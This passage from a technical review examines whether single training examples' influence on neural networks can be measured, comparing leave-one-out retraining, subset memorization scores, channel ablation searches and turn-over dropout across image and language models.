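The correlations in the first two columns are imprecise. With 20 deletions, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, and most of these do not. Each retraining result also seems to come from a single run, so some of the disagreement may come from random variation in the retrained networks rather than a difference between questions. The PBRF largely avoids this variation because it stays close to one finished network.

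Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many of the purposes that led people to use influence functions, such as finding wrong labels. The blog post reports a result from their appendix that, with 10% of the labels in MNIST changed, the tenth of the examples with the highest estimated self-influence contains about 60% of the wrong labels. That is useful for cleaning data, but it does not show that deleting any particular example would have the predicted effect.

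### Many examples at once

Feldman and Zhang estimated every example's self-influence from the same set of training runs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so any given picture was used to train some networks but not others. A picture's estimated memorization score is the share of networks trained on it that label it correctly, minus the share of the remaining networks that do.

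They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. When there were 4,000 networks, each picture was used to train about 2,800 of them and left out for the other 1,200. With these numbers, their error bound gives a typical error of at most about 0.035 for all pictures at once.

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures had memorization scores above 0.25. Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a training picture and a test picture of the same class. The training picture had to have a score of at least 0.25 and raise the probability of a correct answer on the test picture by at least 0.15. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Most of the test pictures in these pairs, including 774 of the 888 in CIFAR-100, depended this strongly on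 only one training picture.

To check the CIFAR-100 result, they removed all 964 training pictures in the pairs and retrained. Test accuracy fell by 2.46 percentage points, about as much as when removing 11,000 random pictures. Nearly all of the loss was on the test pictures in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72.1% to 45.4%. This confirms that the estimates identify pictures that matter, though it tests them only as a group.

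Like counterfactual memorization, the subset score averages an example's effect over many smaller datasets, so it can differ from the effect of removing the example from the full dataset. If a dataset contains two identical pictures and nothing else from which a network could learn their label, the full leave-one-out score of each is 0. In a random 70% subset, however, the other picture is missing about 30% of the time, and the network can then learn the label only from the first, so the subset score is about 0.3. Smaller datasets also produce weaker networks, on which a single example can have a larger effect. Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks reached 72.3% test accuracy when trained on 70% of the data, compared with 75.9% when trained on all of it.

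As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained a single network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 pictures with scores above 0.25 instead of 18,099. The frozen layers had trained on every picture, including those left out when the last layer was retrained. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens before the last layer. Retraining only part of a network therefore badly underestimates an example's influence if the rest was trained on that example.

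### Whether retraining is a gold standard

Researchers often judge influence estimates that need less computation by their agreement with actual retraining. K and Søgaard argue against this because retraining results are unstable. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 pictures from MNIST, and As from Bs, using about 800 from CoMNIST, a similar collection. For each of 200 test pictures, they measured the influence of every training picture by leave-one-out retraining. They then repeated the procedure with other random choices and compared the scores.

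| What changed between repetitions | Correlation, MNIST | Correlation, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| Order of the data | 0.112 | 0.004 |
| Batch size | 0.147 | 0.014 |

Between networks with different starting weights, the most influential tenth of the examples overlapped by 19% on MNIST and 12% on CoMNIST, when chance would give 10%. Knowing which examples mattered in one network was therefore almost no help in predicting which would matter in another. The classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate, so most deletions probably had very small effects.

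K and Søgaard also object to the definition itself. An example's influence depends on what else is in the data, as with *a* and its copy *a*′ in the three-neuron model, and on the state of the network. If an example first appears at step *k*, removing it changes every later state, and they argue that one cannot credit the whole difference in loss to that example. They propose averaging influence over model states and judging methods by how well they detect poisoned data, meaning examples planted by an attacker.

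These are good reasons not to treat one retraining run as a measure of an example's general importance. But both kinds of dependence are part of the effect of deleting an example, so retraining still measures that effect directly, even if the result is unstable. One run gives a poor estimate of the average effect, and more runs can fix that. A stable measure is not necessarily accurate. Some of the estimates K and Søgaard tested that need little compute hardly changed between seeds, yet they were the worst at detecting poisoned examples. Detecting poisoned examples is a useful test, but of a different ability from measuring the effect of deletion.

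Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the effect of removing one example can be distinguished from noise. They used even smaller datasets, with 150 training pictures of three digits from MNIST and 500 from CIFAR-10, so that they could test every combination of training and test picture. For each combination, they collected 50 versions of a two-layer convolutional network trained with the example and 50 trained without it. Each set of 50 consisted of the last five saved states from each of ten runs. They calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the example had no effect.

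With different starting weights for each of the ten runs, the average p-value was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. With fixed starting weights and different batches, it was 0.025 and 0.487. Starting weights were therefore the larger source of noise, and fixing them was enough to make typical effects detectable on MNIST. More complex networks were noisier. With fixed starting weights on MNIST, adding a third layer raised the average p-value from 0.025 to 0.370. Combinations with a clear, consistent effect were rare but appeared in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on influence estimates only for those.

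However, their test probably overstates the problem. It compares every network trained with the example to every network trained without it, so differences between seeds count as noise even though the runs came in pairs with the same starting weights. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, but the CIFAR-10 average was 0.692. Comparing each network with its partner would have detected smaller effects.

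### Fixing the seed, or measuring the whole distribution

More recent work responds to seed noise in two ways. One is to keep the random choices fixed and study a single model. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, differentiates backward through every step of training to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would affect the final loss. They tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or 500 pictures, and retraining with the same seed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. MAGIC needs a smooth training procedure, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. It also needs a separate backward pass through all of training for each prediction, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out.

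In November 2026, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested MAGIC's accuracy in *MathaMAGICal*, using language models of 86 million and 152 million parameters that were learning arithmetic. Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting their growth gave finite scores, but the rank correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is not distinguishable from chance. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99.

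Even where the scores were accurate, they did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues scored the same 512-token blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlation between rankings was never above 0.09. The kinds of data the model was most sensitive to did stay the same across runs. Deleting whole categories also had clear effects. After worked examples were removed, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after the same amount of random data was removed.

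The other response is to measure the variation between seeds too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy". In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, their predictions had a correlation near zero with individual retraining runs. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9, even though the runs with and without the example used independent seeds. This is the best evidence that removing a single example has a real average effect that noise usually hides. It also weakens any conclusion drawn from one retraining run per example, including part of the disagreement Bae and colleagues found.

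Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested how much an average can miss. They ranked random subsets of the training data by how much removing each subset changed the average output, and again by how much it changed the variance between seeds. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST, about what chance would give. *f-INE* (2025) also works with distributions and defines influence as a statistical test of whether training with an example can be distinguished from training without it. It compares distributions of gradient products rather than the outputs of retrained networks, so it only estimates what retraining would show.

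### One row of text in GPT-2

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, reported a direct test in a language model. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, each with 124 million parameters, from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, one for each combination of eight seeds and four versions of the training data. In three versions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a row containing a 194-token passage. One passage described a real person whom the training data mentioned four times, one described an invented person, and one consisted of random keyboard characters. The fourth version left the batch unchanged. Copies with the same seed had identical weights until step 200 and trained deterministically afterwards, so any later difference came from that one row.

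Speck and Shepard measured learning by the loss on the passage. They compared the model that had seen the passage with the model that had seen the other fluent passage, because the rest of the replaced row was the same in both. Fifty steps after seeing the passage, the first model's loss on it was lower than the second's by 0.039 nats for the invented passage and 0.044 nats for the real one. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and these differences correspond to a probability about 4% higher per token. Both differences appeared in all eight seeds, but Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either one by the end of training.

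For the invented passage, this shows that the advantage shrank, because Speck and Shepard calculated that they would probably have detected a final difference of 0.025 nats, which is less than the original 0.039. For the real passage, the threshold was 0.079 nats, well above the original 0.044, so the test could easily have missed an advantage that had not shrunk. The estimate was slightly negative, at −0.009 nats, but that is weak evidence that the advantage shrank. They added these measurements after seeing their main results and had not registered them in advance.

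At the end of training, models with a replaced row differed from the unaltered model by up to 0.052 nats on a passage they had not been trained on. Comparing each model only with its unaltered counterpart would have made this shared drift look like memory of the passage.

By contrast, the weights of an altered model and its partner moved further apart during training. Fifty steps after the replacement, the distance between them was 0.4% of the typical distance between models with different seeds, and by the end of training it was 44.1%. By this measure, replacing one row out of more than two million had almost half as much effect as changing every random choice.

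Speck and Shepard got a very different answer from a second measure, the loss barrier. They mixed the weights of two finished models in different proportions and measured how far the loss of the mixtures rose above the straight line between the two original losses. A low barrier suggests that training has led the two models to similar solutions. The barrier between an altered model and its partner was 0.148 nats, only 3.0% of the 4.93 nats between models with different seeds. This percentage is not strictly comparable with the 44.1% from the first measure. The loss of mixtures of models with different seeds may be near its practical ceiling, and those models can also be far apart because they arrange similar neurons in a different order. Speck and Shepard therefore treat 44.1% as a lower bound.

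The result of a retraining experiment thus depends on when and how the researcher measures it. The row had a clear effect when measured on the passage after 50 steps, but Speck and Shepard could detect none in the finished model. The second result is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to delete the row from the training data. It doesn't show that single examples rarely matter in finished networks, because this row appeared once, early in training, whereas an image classifier may train on each picture 50 times or more.

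Random characters moved the weights as far as fluent text did, to within 2%, at every point Speck and Shepard measured, so the large change in the weights is not evidence that the finished model remembered the passage. A researcher who compared the weights of networks trained with and without an example to look for its neurons would probably find changes throughout the network, most of them unrelated to what the example taught.

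## Experiments that ablate neurons in an ordinary trained network

To ablate the neurons behind one training example in an ordinary trained network, a researcher must search for them and then check whether the search found what retraining without the example would have removed.

### Searching for one example's neurons

Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to a random wrong class. A network can usually predict such a label only by memorizing it, so wrong labels are a cheap substitute for leave-one-out scores. They then took 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean training pictures and repeated four steps for each:

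1. Add random noise to the picture five times and average the network's outputs for the noisy copies.
2. Score every channel by how strongly a change in its weights would raise the loss on this picture while lowering the average loss on a random batch of training pictures.
3. Set the output of the highest-scoring channel to zero.
4. Stop if the network no longer predicts the picture's training label. Otherwise, return to step 1.

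The channel chosen in each round is

$$(l,j)^*=\arg\max_{l,j}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_l}\Big(\ell(\bar F(x_i),y_i)-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathcal{L}(S,\bar F)\Big)\Big]_j$$

Here *l* is the layer, *j* is the channel, and θ*ₗ* is the layer's weights. *F̄* is the network with its output averaged over the noisy copies, ℓ is the loss on the chosen picture, and the last term is the average loss on the training data, which the search estimates from the random batch. Subtracting that term steers the search away from channels that matter for most pictures. Without the noise, a search that follows gradients could exploit adversarial weaknesses, where a tiny, carefully aimed change flips a prediction, instead of finding neurons that matter.

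Predictions for mislabelled pictures flipped after an average of 5.1 channels were ablated, compared with 15.7 for clean ones. Fewer than ten channels were enough for more than 90% of the mislabelled pictures. In both groups, the channels were spread similarly across many layers. Maini and colleagues averaged each picture's count over 30 training runs, which makes the comparison less sensitive to the seed. However, the average does not identify a fixed set of neurons, because a channel in one network generally has no counterpart in a network trained from another seed.

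Switching off a mislabelled picture's channels also did less damage to accuracy on the rest of the training set, which was on average 10% higher than after switching off a clean picture's channels. This is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems, because the search had switched off three times as many channels for the clean pictures.

The count can help find wrong labels. Its AUC was 0.89, meaning that a random mislabelled picture will need fewer channels than a random clean one about 89% of the time. Two measures that involve no ablation did about as well: how late the network learns an example (0.87) and how soon it forgets the example when later training leaves it out (0.93). Maini and colleagues then developed example-tied dropout, which assigns neurons to examples during training.

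### Retraining one layer on clean data

In the same study, Maini and colleagues tested whether memorization is isolated in particular layers. They reset one layer of the trained network to its random starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on clean pictures only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, although the reset layer had been retrained without them.

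A likely explanation is that the frozen layers had learned to process a frog labelled "truck" much as they process real trucks. A reset layer that learns to recognize trucks from clean pictures would then treat the frog as a truck too. Resetting the layer erased everything it had learned from the mislabelled pictures, but their influence remained, so isolation fails if a researcher removes only what one of these layers learned.

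If the wrong labels come back, the other layers must contain enough information to produce them, but their absence doesn't show that the layer was necessary. The layer may still have been unnecessary, because training can settle on a different solution that fits the clean pictures equally well. For layer 5 of a network trained on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% during retraining, then ended below 10%. The peak showed that the other layers still held the information.

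Maini and colleagues repeated the test with correctly labelled but atypical pictures, training the reset layer only on typical ones. Every layer passed, so the influence of atypical pictures seems even more spread out than that of wrong labels.

Their measurements of gradients support the same conclusion. The mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much to the total size of the gradients as the other nine tenths, and no layer stood out. While the network was learning the wrong labels, the average gradients of the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of that period (−1 would be exactly opposite). The clean pictures were therefore counteracting the mislabelled ones throughout the network. Their effect would have been different if the mislabelled pictures had been absent from training, and ablation leaves out this compensation.

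### Why a needed neuron need not hold the example's effect

A channel can be necessary for a memorized prediction even though the information that makes the prediction wrong lies elsewhere. The layer experiment is evidence for this, because the critical channels were spread over many layers, while most layers could relearn their part from clean data. Finding that a few neurons are necessary for the prediction on a training example therefore doesn't show that they hold what the network learned from that example.

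The search does not test where the information came from. It needs a picture, a label and a trained network, but does not use the fact that the network trained on the picture. One could run it on a correctly classified test picture and get a set of critical channels, although that picture had no influence on training. The search also returns about 16 channels for clean training pictures, such as a typical picture of a frog, even though retraining without that picture would hardly change the network's prediction for it. Those channels hold what the network learned about frogs from the whole dataset.

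The difference in counts could come from memorization in a few dedicated neurons, or from predictions of wrong labels being more fragile. If the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the next one, zeroing almost any few useful channels may flip the prediction. Ablating the same number of random channels from the same layers would help distinguish these explanations, as would comparing pictures with equal margins.

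A flipped prediction is also weak evidence that a training example's effect has been removed. The search stops as soon as the network predicts any other class, whereas a network retrained without a mislabelled frog image would usually classify it as a frog. Even when the final predictions agree, the layers before the output may differ. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) compares networks edited to forget a whole class with networks retrained without it. One of its tests fits a linear map from the edited network's last hidden layer to the original network's, then measures accuracy on the forgotten class again. The table gives results for the digit 3 in MNIST.

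| Network | Accuracy on the digit 3 | Accuracy after the linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Retrained without the digit | 0% | 58.6% |
| Fine-tuned to forget it | 0% | 84.1% |
| Edited with NegGrad+ | 0% | 93.3% |
| Edited with SSD | 36.7% | 97.1% |

NegGrad+ trains the network to do badly on the unwanted data and well on the rest. SSD is the closest of these methods to ablation because it shrinks the weights that matter especially for the unwanted data, without further training. SSD removed most of the correct predictions but left as much recoverable information as the original network had. The fine-tuned network had 0% accuracy, the same as a retrained network, but its hidden layer was also much closer to the original's. Five retrained networks scored between 47% and 71% on the mapped test, so differences between random seeds do not explain the gap.

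The retrained networks are an essential baseline. One network had trained without any 3s, but after the researchers refitted only its last layer on all ten digits, it reached 95.3% accuracy on 3s. The features it had learned from other digits were evidently good enough to recognize a 3. So recovering a class from a network's hidden features doesn't prove that those features were trained on that class.

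Mislabelled pictures may also be an unusually easy case for ablation. In language models, *Memorization Sinks* (2025) compares artificial, highly atypical sequences with ones that resemble ordinary text. Pruning neurons had difficulty removing either kind. A more refined way of choosing neurons did less damage to the model but still had difficulty removing the ordinary-looking text. The study suggests that the model memorizes such text partly through mechanisms it also uses for its general abilities, and shows in a simplified mathematical setting that gradient descent tends toward solutions of this kind. If the same holds for images, results on random wrong labels will overstate how well a search can isolate a typical picture.

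Some evidence that memorization is concentrated in a few neurons comes from groups of examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons contributes more than others to memorizing examples from minority groups, and that searches based on either gradients or weight size can find such neurons. But *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that zeroing two important attention heads (components that move information between words) in a language model harmed its reasoning much more than its recall of memorized labels, and concluded that the model spreads memorized labels over many signals. The two results need not conflict, because heads chosen for their general importance may not be the ones that matter most for a particular memorized label.

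### Tracing updates during training

A better link between an example and parts of a network would use the training history. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) splits each change in a sequence's loss into contributions from individual training sequences and groups of weights. Each contribution depends on how far an update moves the weights, how sensitive the loss is to that movement, and how well the two directions line up. Such a contribution plays much the same role as *u*ᵢⱼ in the three-neuron model.

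Eichin and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, using 32 sequences of each of four kinds per model. Because the saved data do not include everything needed to reconstruct the original updates, they inserted each sequence into a batch at every checkpoint they used and calculated the update it would have produced. In the model with one billion parameters, the updates from memorized sequences lined up more closely with those sequences' own loss gradients than the updates from unmemorized sequences did with theirs. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized sequences that were repeated frequently, about 0.25 for rare memorized sequences, and 0.18 for unmemorized ones.

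They then intervened on a small set of weights that had been influential early in training, mostly in the lower layers, and this removed the memorization from the final model. This is better evidence of a link to the data than searching the finished network can provide, though it concerns weights rather than whole neurons. It still doesn't show what retraining would do. For the frequently repeated sequences, updates from other data worked against the memorized text for most of training, so compensation is possible.

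### Redundant neurons

Ablating neurons one at a time can miss the effect of redundant neurons, such as neurons 2 and 3 in the three-neuron model. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) argue that this redundancy is why ablating a single neuron often has a negligible effect in real networks. They trained plain networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 random starts per setting, and switched off increasing numbers of neurons. Switching off several neurons together often had a larger effect than the sum of their single effects. Meyes and colleagues had found the same for pairs of neurons in their digit classifier.

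The search of Maini and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it keeps earlier channels off while it looks for the next. Once one of two redundant channels is off, the other becomes important and the search can find it. But the search has to choose the first while the second still works, when the gradient may give no reason to pick either. It may then turn off a larger number of other channels instead. The counts of 5.1 and 15.7 are therefore upper bounds on the size of the smallest sets that would flip the predictions. Trying every set is not feasible, because a network with 2,306 channels has about 2.7 million pairs and 540 trillion sets of five.

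Redundancy also makes a successful flip limited evidence that the example's influence is isolated in the ablated channels. Several different sets of channels might flip the same prediction, and the search returns only one. The rest of the network may still contain other copies of the example's influence that are too weak to determine the prediction on this query but would affect the prediction on another.

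### What to put in a neuron's place

The number of neurons a search finds also depends on what replaces their outputs. Maini and colleagues used zero. Other common choices are the neuron's average output and its output on a randomly chosen input. Li and Janson propose using the constant that disturbs the network least:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{X}\,L\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

*M*(*X*) is the original model's output on input *X*, *M*_A(*X*, *a*) is its output when component *A* is fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between the two outputs. No other replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller average effect. Any extra damage from setting the component to zero or its mean must therefore come from spoofing, the insertion of false information.

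That extra damage can be large. Li and Janson ablated components of GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to name the right one of two people. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of the effect of using the mean, and 17.7% of the effect of using a random input's value. By this measure, almost nine tenths of the typical effect of zeroing a component came from using zero as the replacement value.

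The problem may be smaller in image classifiers, whose neurons often output zero anyway. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, and found that replacing outputs with the mean made their networks slightly more robust in only a few cases. Still, Maini and colleagues might not have found the same figure of 5.1 channels with another replacement value. If zeros disrupted the later layers, a less disruptive value would probably have required ablating more channels.

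Optimal ablation does not determine which value is right for measuring a training example's influence. Li and Janson average over many inputs because the best constant for the query alone would be the neuron's original output on that query, and the ablation would do nothing. The researcher must therefore choose a wider set of inputs, and the result will depend on that choice. More fundamentally, a network trained without the example would have a working neuron in that position, with an output that varies with the input, rather than a constant.

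### Component attribution by regression

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* introduces component attribution by regression (COAR), which measures each component's contribution when others may also be off. The researchers divided a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 into 2,306 convolutional filters. They switched off a random 10% of the filters, recorded the hard margin on a chosen picture, and repeated this 50,000 times. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of filters that are on, with one coefficient per filter.

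The researchers tested the coefficients on new random ablations, and the predicted margins had an average correlation of 0.75 with the actual margins. Adding up the effects of switching off one filter at a time gave a correlation of 0.52, and an estimate based on each filter's weights and gradients gave 0.24. The last result is a reason for caution about any search that picks neurons by gradient, since the slope at the current weights can poorly predict the effect of setting them to zero. Maini and colleagues, however, use a different score and recompute it after every ablation.

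COAR only partly accounts for redundancy. It switches off 10% of the filters in each trial, so a filter is sometimes off at the same time as its backup, and the regression can detect that the filter matters. But a linear model cannot represent an effect that appears only when both filters are off. It would assign each filter roughly a tenth of the joint effect, because the other is off in about a tenth of the trials. It would then predict that switching off both has only about a fifth of its true effect.

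Each COAR coefficient estimates how much one filter contributes to the margin on the picture chosen as the query. The training set stays the same throughout the 50,000 trials, so the scores don't measure what would change if a training example were missing. To score training examples by the same kind of regression, a researcher would have to train many networks, each on a different selection of examples, as Feldman and Zhang did with random subsets. A COAR score could help someone choose neurons to ablate, but linking those neurons to a training example would require other evidence.

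### Ablation followed by retraining

Further training after an ablation lets the rest of the network adjust, which brings the procedure closer to leave-one-out retraining. But if the data for this further training still include the example, the network can learn it again, and the experiment then measures whether the network can replace the ablated neurons.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ran an ablation experiment on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight. They sorted all the weights in a network by absolute size, divided them into ten equal groups, set one group to zero and held it there during 20 epochs of retraining. In two ResNets, accuracy recovered after they removed any group except the largest tenth, and sometimes exceeded the original. Within the largest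 tenth, the lasting damage came mainly from removing a narrow band of weights around the top 0.1%.

Most of what these ablations destroyed was therefore replaceable, and a measurement immediately after the ablation would have overstated how much the network needed those weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that lost capacity may partly explain the failure to recover, and that they have no estimates of variation between runs. Their experiment does not measure any example's influence, because they did not remove an example from the data or use one to choose which weights to ablate.

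Retraining can also remove a behaviour that ablation alone leaves intact. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) studied language models that had learned to write insecure code from examples marked as code to avoid. He identified four features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, that were more active when the model wrote such code. Holding them at zero while the model ran left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the same features held at zero reduced it to 0%. Enkhbayar concludes that other pathways compensate for the missing features while the model runs. However, fine-tuning can change behaviour by itself, so isolating the contribution of the zeroed features requires a comparison with identical fine-tuning that leaves them on.

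The layer experiment by Maini and colleagues is the closest of these to leave-one-out retraining, because it resets part of the network and withholds the examples in question. But the frozen layers still retained the examples' influence.

### Learning changes to activations from subsets of data

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, also keep the trained network and change its activations, but their method itself links those changes to the training data. They assign every training example to several random subsets, then train a small "steering operator" for each subset. The operator adjusts the activations at one layer while the network's own weights stay frozen.

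Training an operator balances three goals: lowering the loss on the examples in its subset, leaving predictions on other examples alone, and making the effects of adjustments add up across subsets. To score a query, Dagli and colleagues apply each operator in turn and record how much the query's loss changes. They then look for a small number of training examples whose individual influences would explain all those changes. This resembles finding a few faulty parts by testing many overlapping batches.

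Dagli and colleagues train the operators to imitate additional training on a subset, then use the result to predict the effect of removing that subset. The operators' training never includes a network that was trained without the subset. The operators also hold other predictions in place, which makes them similar to the PBRF of Bae and colleagues, and like the PBRF they leave out compensation.

Dagli and colleagues therefore checked the scores against actual retraining. They trained language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters on 256 random subsets, each containing about 30% of the data, and compared the actual losses on 500 queries with the losses predicted from the scores. The average rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.18, which was higher than for any other method they tested but still left most of the variation unexplained.

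In similar checks on small image models, STRIDE had the highest correlation on MNIST and was competitive on FashionMNIST, but two gradient-based methods did better with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, retraining without the highest-scoring training examples for a query lowered the probability of the query's original class much more than random removals did on MNIST and FashionMNIST. This is good evidence that the highest-scoring examples matter, though they were removed in groups rather than one at a time.

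Dagli and colleagues also report that a small share of the training examples accounts for most of the influence on a query. Their own scores are weak evidence for this, because the recovery step favours solutions in which most scores are exactly zero. In the language models, a typical query had only 53 to 56 training examples with nonzero scores.

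## Experiments that assign neurons to examples during training

After a network is trained, developers have to guess which neurons a particular example changed, unless they decided before training which neurons each example could update and recorded the assignments. The two main methods for doing this are both variants of dropout. Turn-over dropout scores the influence of any one training example on any query. Example-tied dropout concentrates what a network memorizes in a reserved set of neurons, which the developer then switches off all at once.

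### Turn-over dropout

Ordinary dropout, a common defence against overfitting, uses a new random mask at every gradient step to turn off some of the neurons. Those neurons output zero and receive no gradient in that step, and the training program scales up the outputs of the others to compensate. After training, all the neurons are on.

Kobayashi and colleagues kept most of this but gave each training example *z* one random mask, *m*(*z*), for the whole run. The mask leaves on about half the neurons in the layers it covers, and a gradient step on *z* updates only those. The flipped mask, *m̃*(*z*), leaves on exactly the other half. Since *z* never updates that half, it can stand in for a network trained without *z*, and the half that *z* did train can stand in for a network trained with it. The influence of *z* on a query *q* is then

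$$\hat I(z,q)=L\big(q;\theta_{\tilde m(z)}\big)-L\big(q;\theta_{m(z)}\big)$$

where *L* is the loss on the query and the subscript shows which mask is in force. A positive score means that the half trained on *z* does better on the query, so *z* helped. One trained network serves for every example, and a stored seed is enough to regenerate all the masks.

The first term is an ordinary ablation that sets *M*(*z*), the neurons that *z* trained, to zero. The ablation estimand would subtract the loss of the full network in place of the second term. But the full network has twice as many active neurons as either half, so part of the difference would reflect size. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried the full network and found no large improvement.

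This design avoids two weaknesses of ablating an ordinary network. First, the later layers have trained with half their inputs at zero, so ablation does not give them inputs unlike those in training. Second, switching off half the network removes much of what it learned from other examples, but this loss is about equal for both halves, so on average it cancels in the subtraction. It may not cancel for a particular pair of example and query, because the two halves are different random networks and their outputs on the query would differ somewhat even if the network had learned nothing from *z*.

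Averaging over several training runs reduces this noise. Kobayashi and colleagues used a small language model to score the self-influence of each word in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and averaged the scores over ten seeds. High scores clustered on rare names, such as the surnames in the cast list of a play. A model could hardly learn these words from anywhere else in the data, so the scores are at least plausible.

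### Tests of turn-over dropout

The best evidence for the method comes from loss curves. Kobayashi and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on 25,000 examples from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The loss on the training examples fell as usual when each was run with its own mask, but stayed close to the test loss when the masks were flipped. Retraining without *z* should produce the same pattern, because *z* is then no different from a test example.

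However, the curves are averages over thousands of examples, so a method that gave every example the same score would also pass this test if that score equaled the average gap between training and test loss. The curves also measure only self-influence, but most uses of the method depend on the influence of one example on another.

BERT was also a favourable case for masking. Kobayashi and colleagues froze its original weights and trained only small added modules and the output layer, applying masks to both. Masking lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 90.2% with 20,000 training examples, and from 90.0% to 88.3% with 5,000. Training became unstable when they masked every layer of BERT instead.

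The same happened with VGGNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, so Kobayashi and colleagues applied the masks only after the 11th layer. Accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 86.2%, and adding ordinary dropout raised it to 91.3%. The unmasked early layers trained on every picture, which they acknowledge makes the method "leaky". They assumed the leak was small, reasoning that early layers of an image classifier learn simple visual statistics that hardly depend on any particular picture.

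Later evidence makes that assumption doubtful. Maini and colleagues found that the channels critical to mislabelled pictures were spread over many layers, and Feldman and Zhang found that nearly all their memorization scores disappeared when they retrained only the last layer. A VGGNet with 11 unmasked layers may therefore memorize a good deal in those layers. Kobayashi and colleagues report no loss curves for this network.

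They also tested whether the scores could identify harmful training data. They trained on film reviews, evaluated on electronics reviews, and used 200 electronics reviews to find the 1% of training examples with the most negative average influence. They then removed these examples and retrained BERT without turn-over dropout, four times for each condition.

| Training data | Accuracy on electronics reviews | Loss |
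|---|---|---|
| All examples | 77.0% ± 0.9 | 0.536 ± 0.063 |
| Without a random 1% | 76.8% ± 1.1 | 0.521 ± 0.030 |
| Without the 1% with the lowest scores | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 0.484 ± 0.008 |

The gain of 1.3 points is about 2.8 standard errors, which is not quite significant at the usual 5% level with only four runs. It gives some support to the claim that the lowest-scoring examples are harmful. This is the only experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues retrained without examples they had scored, and they removed those examples as a group. They did not compare any single score with the result of leave-one-out retraining. *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2021) used the method for the same purpose, summing each training example's influence over a target set and removing the examples with the lowest totals.

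### A leak through shared training

Training on *z* never updates the flipped sub-network, but *z* can still affect it indirectly. Other examples update the sub-network, and those updates can depend on what the network has already learned from *z*. Kobayashi and colleagues write that the sub-network is "not at all affected" by *z*, which is true only of direct updates.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Its output is *A* + *B*, its loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target, and both weights start at 0. With a step size of 0.5, each gradient step adds half of the remaining error to every weight that is on. Two examples, *z* and *z*′, both have a target of 1. Training on *z* updates only *A*, while training on *z*′ updates both weights.

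| Training | *A* | *B* | *A* + *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| After *z* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After *z*, then *z*′ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After *z*′ only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The step on *z* halves the error before the model reaches *z*′, so *z*′ adds only 0.25 to *B*. Without *z*, it would have added 0.5. The flipped mask for *z* leaves only *B* on, but *B*'s value still depends on *z*.

When *z* is its own query, the loss is 0.281 under the flipped mask and 0.031 under the original, which gives a score of 0.25. If *z* had not affected *B*, the flipped loss would have been 0.125 and the score 0.094, so the leak more than doubled the score. The leave-one-out influence of *z* is 0, because the full model outputs 1 whether it is trained with or without *z*.

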